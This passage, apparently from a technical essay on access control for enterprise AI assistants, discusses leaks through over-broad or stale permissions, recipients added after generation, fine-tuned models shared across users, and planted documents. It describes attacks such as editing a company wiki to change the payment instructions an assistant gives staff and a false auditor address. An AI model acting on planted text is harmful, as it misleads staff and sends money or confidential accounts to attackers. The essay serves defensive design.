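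Treating the author of every email in the context as a recipient would stop it, but would severely limit the assistant. After reading one message from a stranger, the assistant could use only what that stranger may read.

Recipients can also change later. If Alice adds Dee to a shared report after the assistant has written part of it, Dee can read text that the assistant drew from documents she isn't allowed to read. To prevent this, the application would have to record the sources of that text and check that Dee may read them before giving her access to the report.

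### Permissions that are too broad or out of date

Access control lists sometimes let people open files they shouldn't. If someone in HR shares a salary table with the whole company by mistake, every filter described here will let it through, and it may end up in a training set for all staff. Employees used to have to know where the table was, but an assistant can bring it up in response to an ordinary question about pay. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report that some Microsoft customers had found that Copilot could let them read HR documents and a chief executive's emails.

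Bhatt and colleagues leave the detection of faulty lists to future work. Microsoft's *FineACL*, the page for the research project behind Copilot Tuning, covers extraction attacks that arise from badly managed lists. Even correct lists wouldn't prevent every leak, because they control access to files rather than facts. If a colleague copies Project X's revenue into meeting notes that Bob may read, the assistant can give him the figure.

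If the search index keeps its own copy of the permissions, that copy can be out of date, and Bob may still find a document for a while after he loses access to it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* describes a similar trade-off between two ways of hiding suspicious new documents. Checking search results against the main record takes effect quickly but can leave too few results, while a filter inside the index is only as current as the data the index returns.

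A change of permissions can affect every user of a fine-tuned model. If Ben loses access to the pricing document, the company has to either stop him from using the model he shares with Ana or train another without that document.

### Planted text that everyone may read

Permission checks protect confidentiality, but they don't establish whether a document is true. A planted document passes them if every recipient may read it. An attacker who can edit a company-wide wiki could still change the payment instructions that the assistant gives to staff.

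The rule does help against the false auditor's address from the previous sections, if the application checks the address that will receive the accounts. The attacker's address isn't on the accounts' access control list, so the application refuses to send the accounts there. It would also refuse to send them to the real auditor unless someone had already added the auditor to the list.
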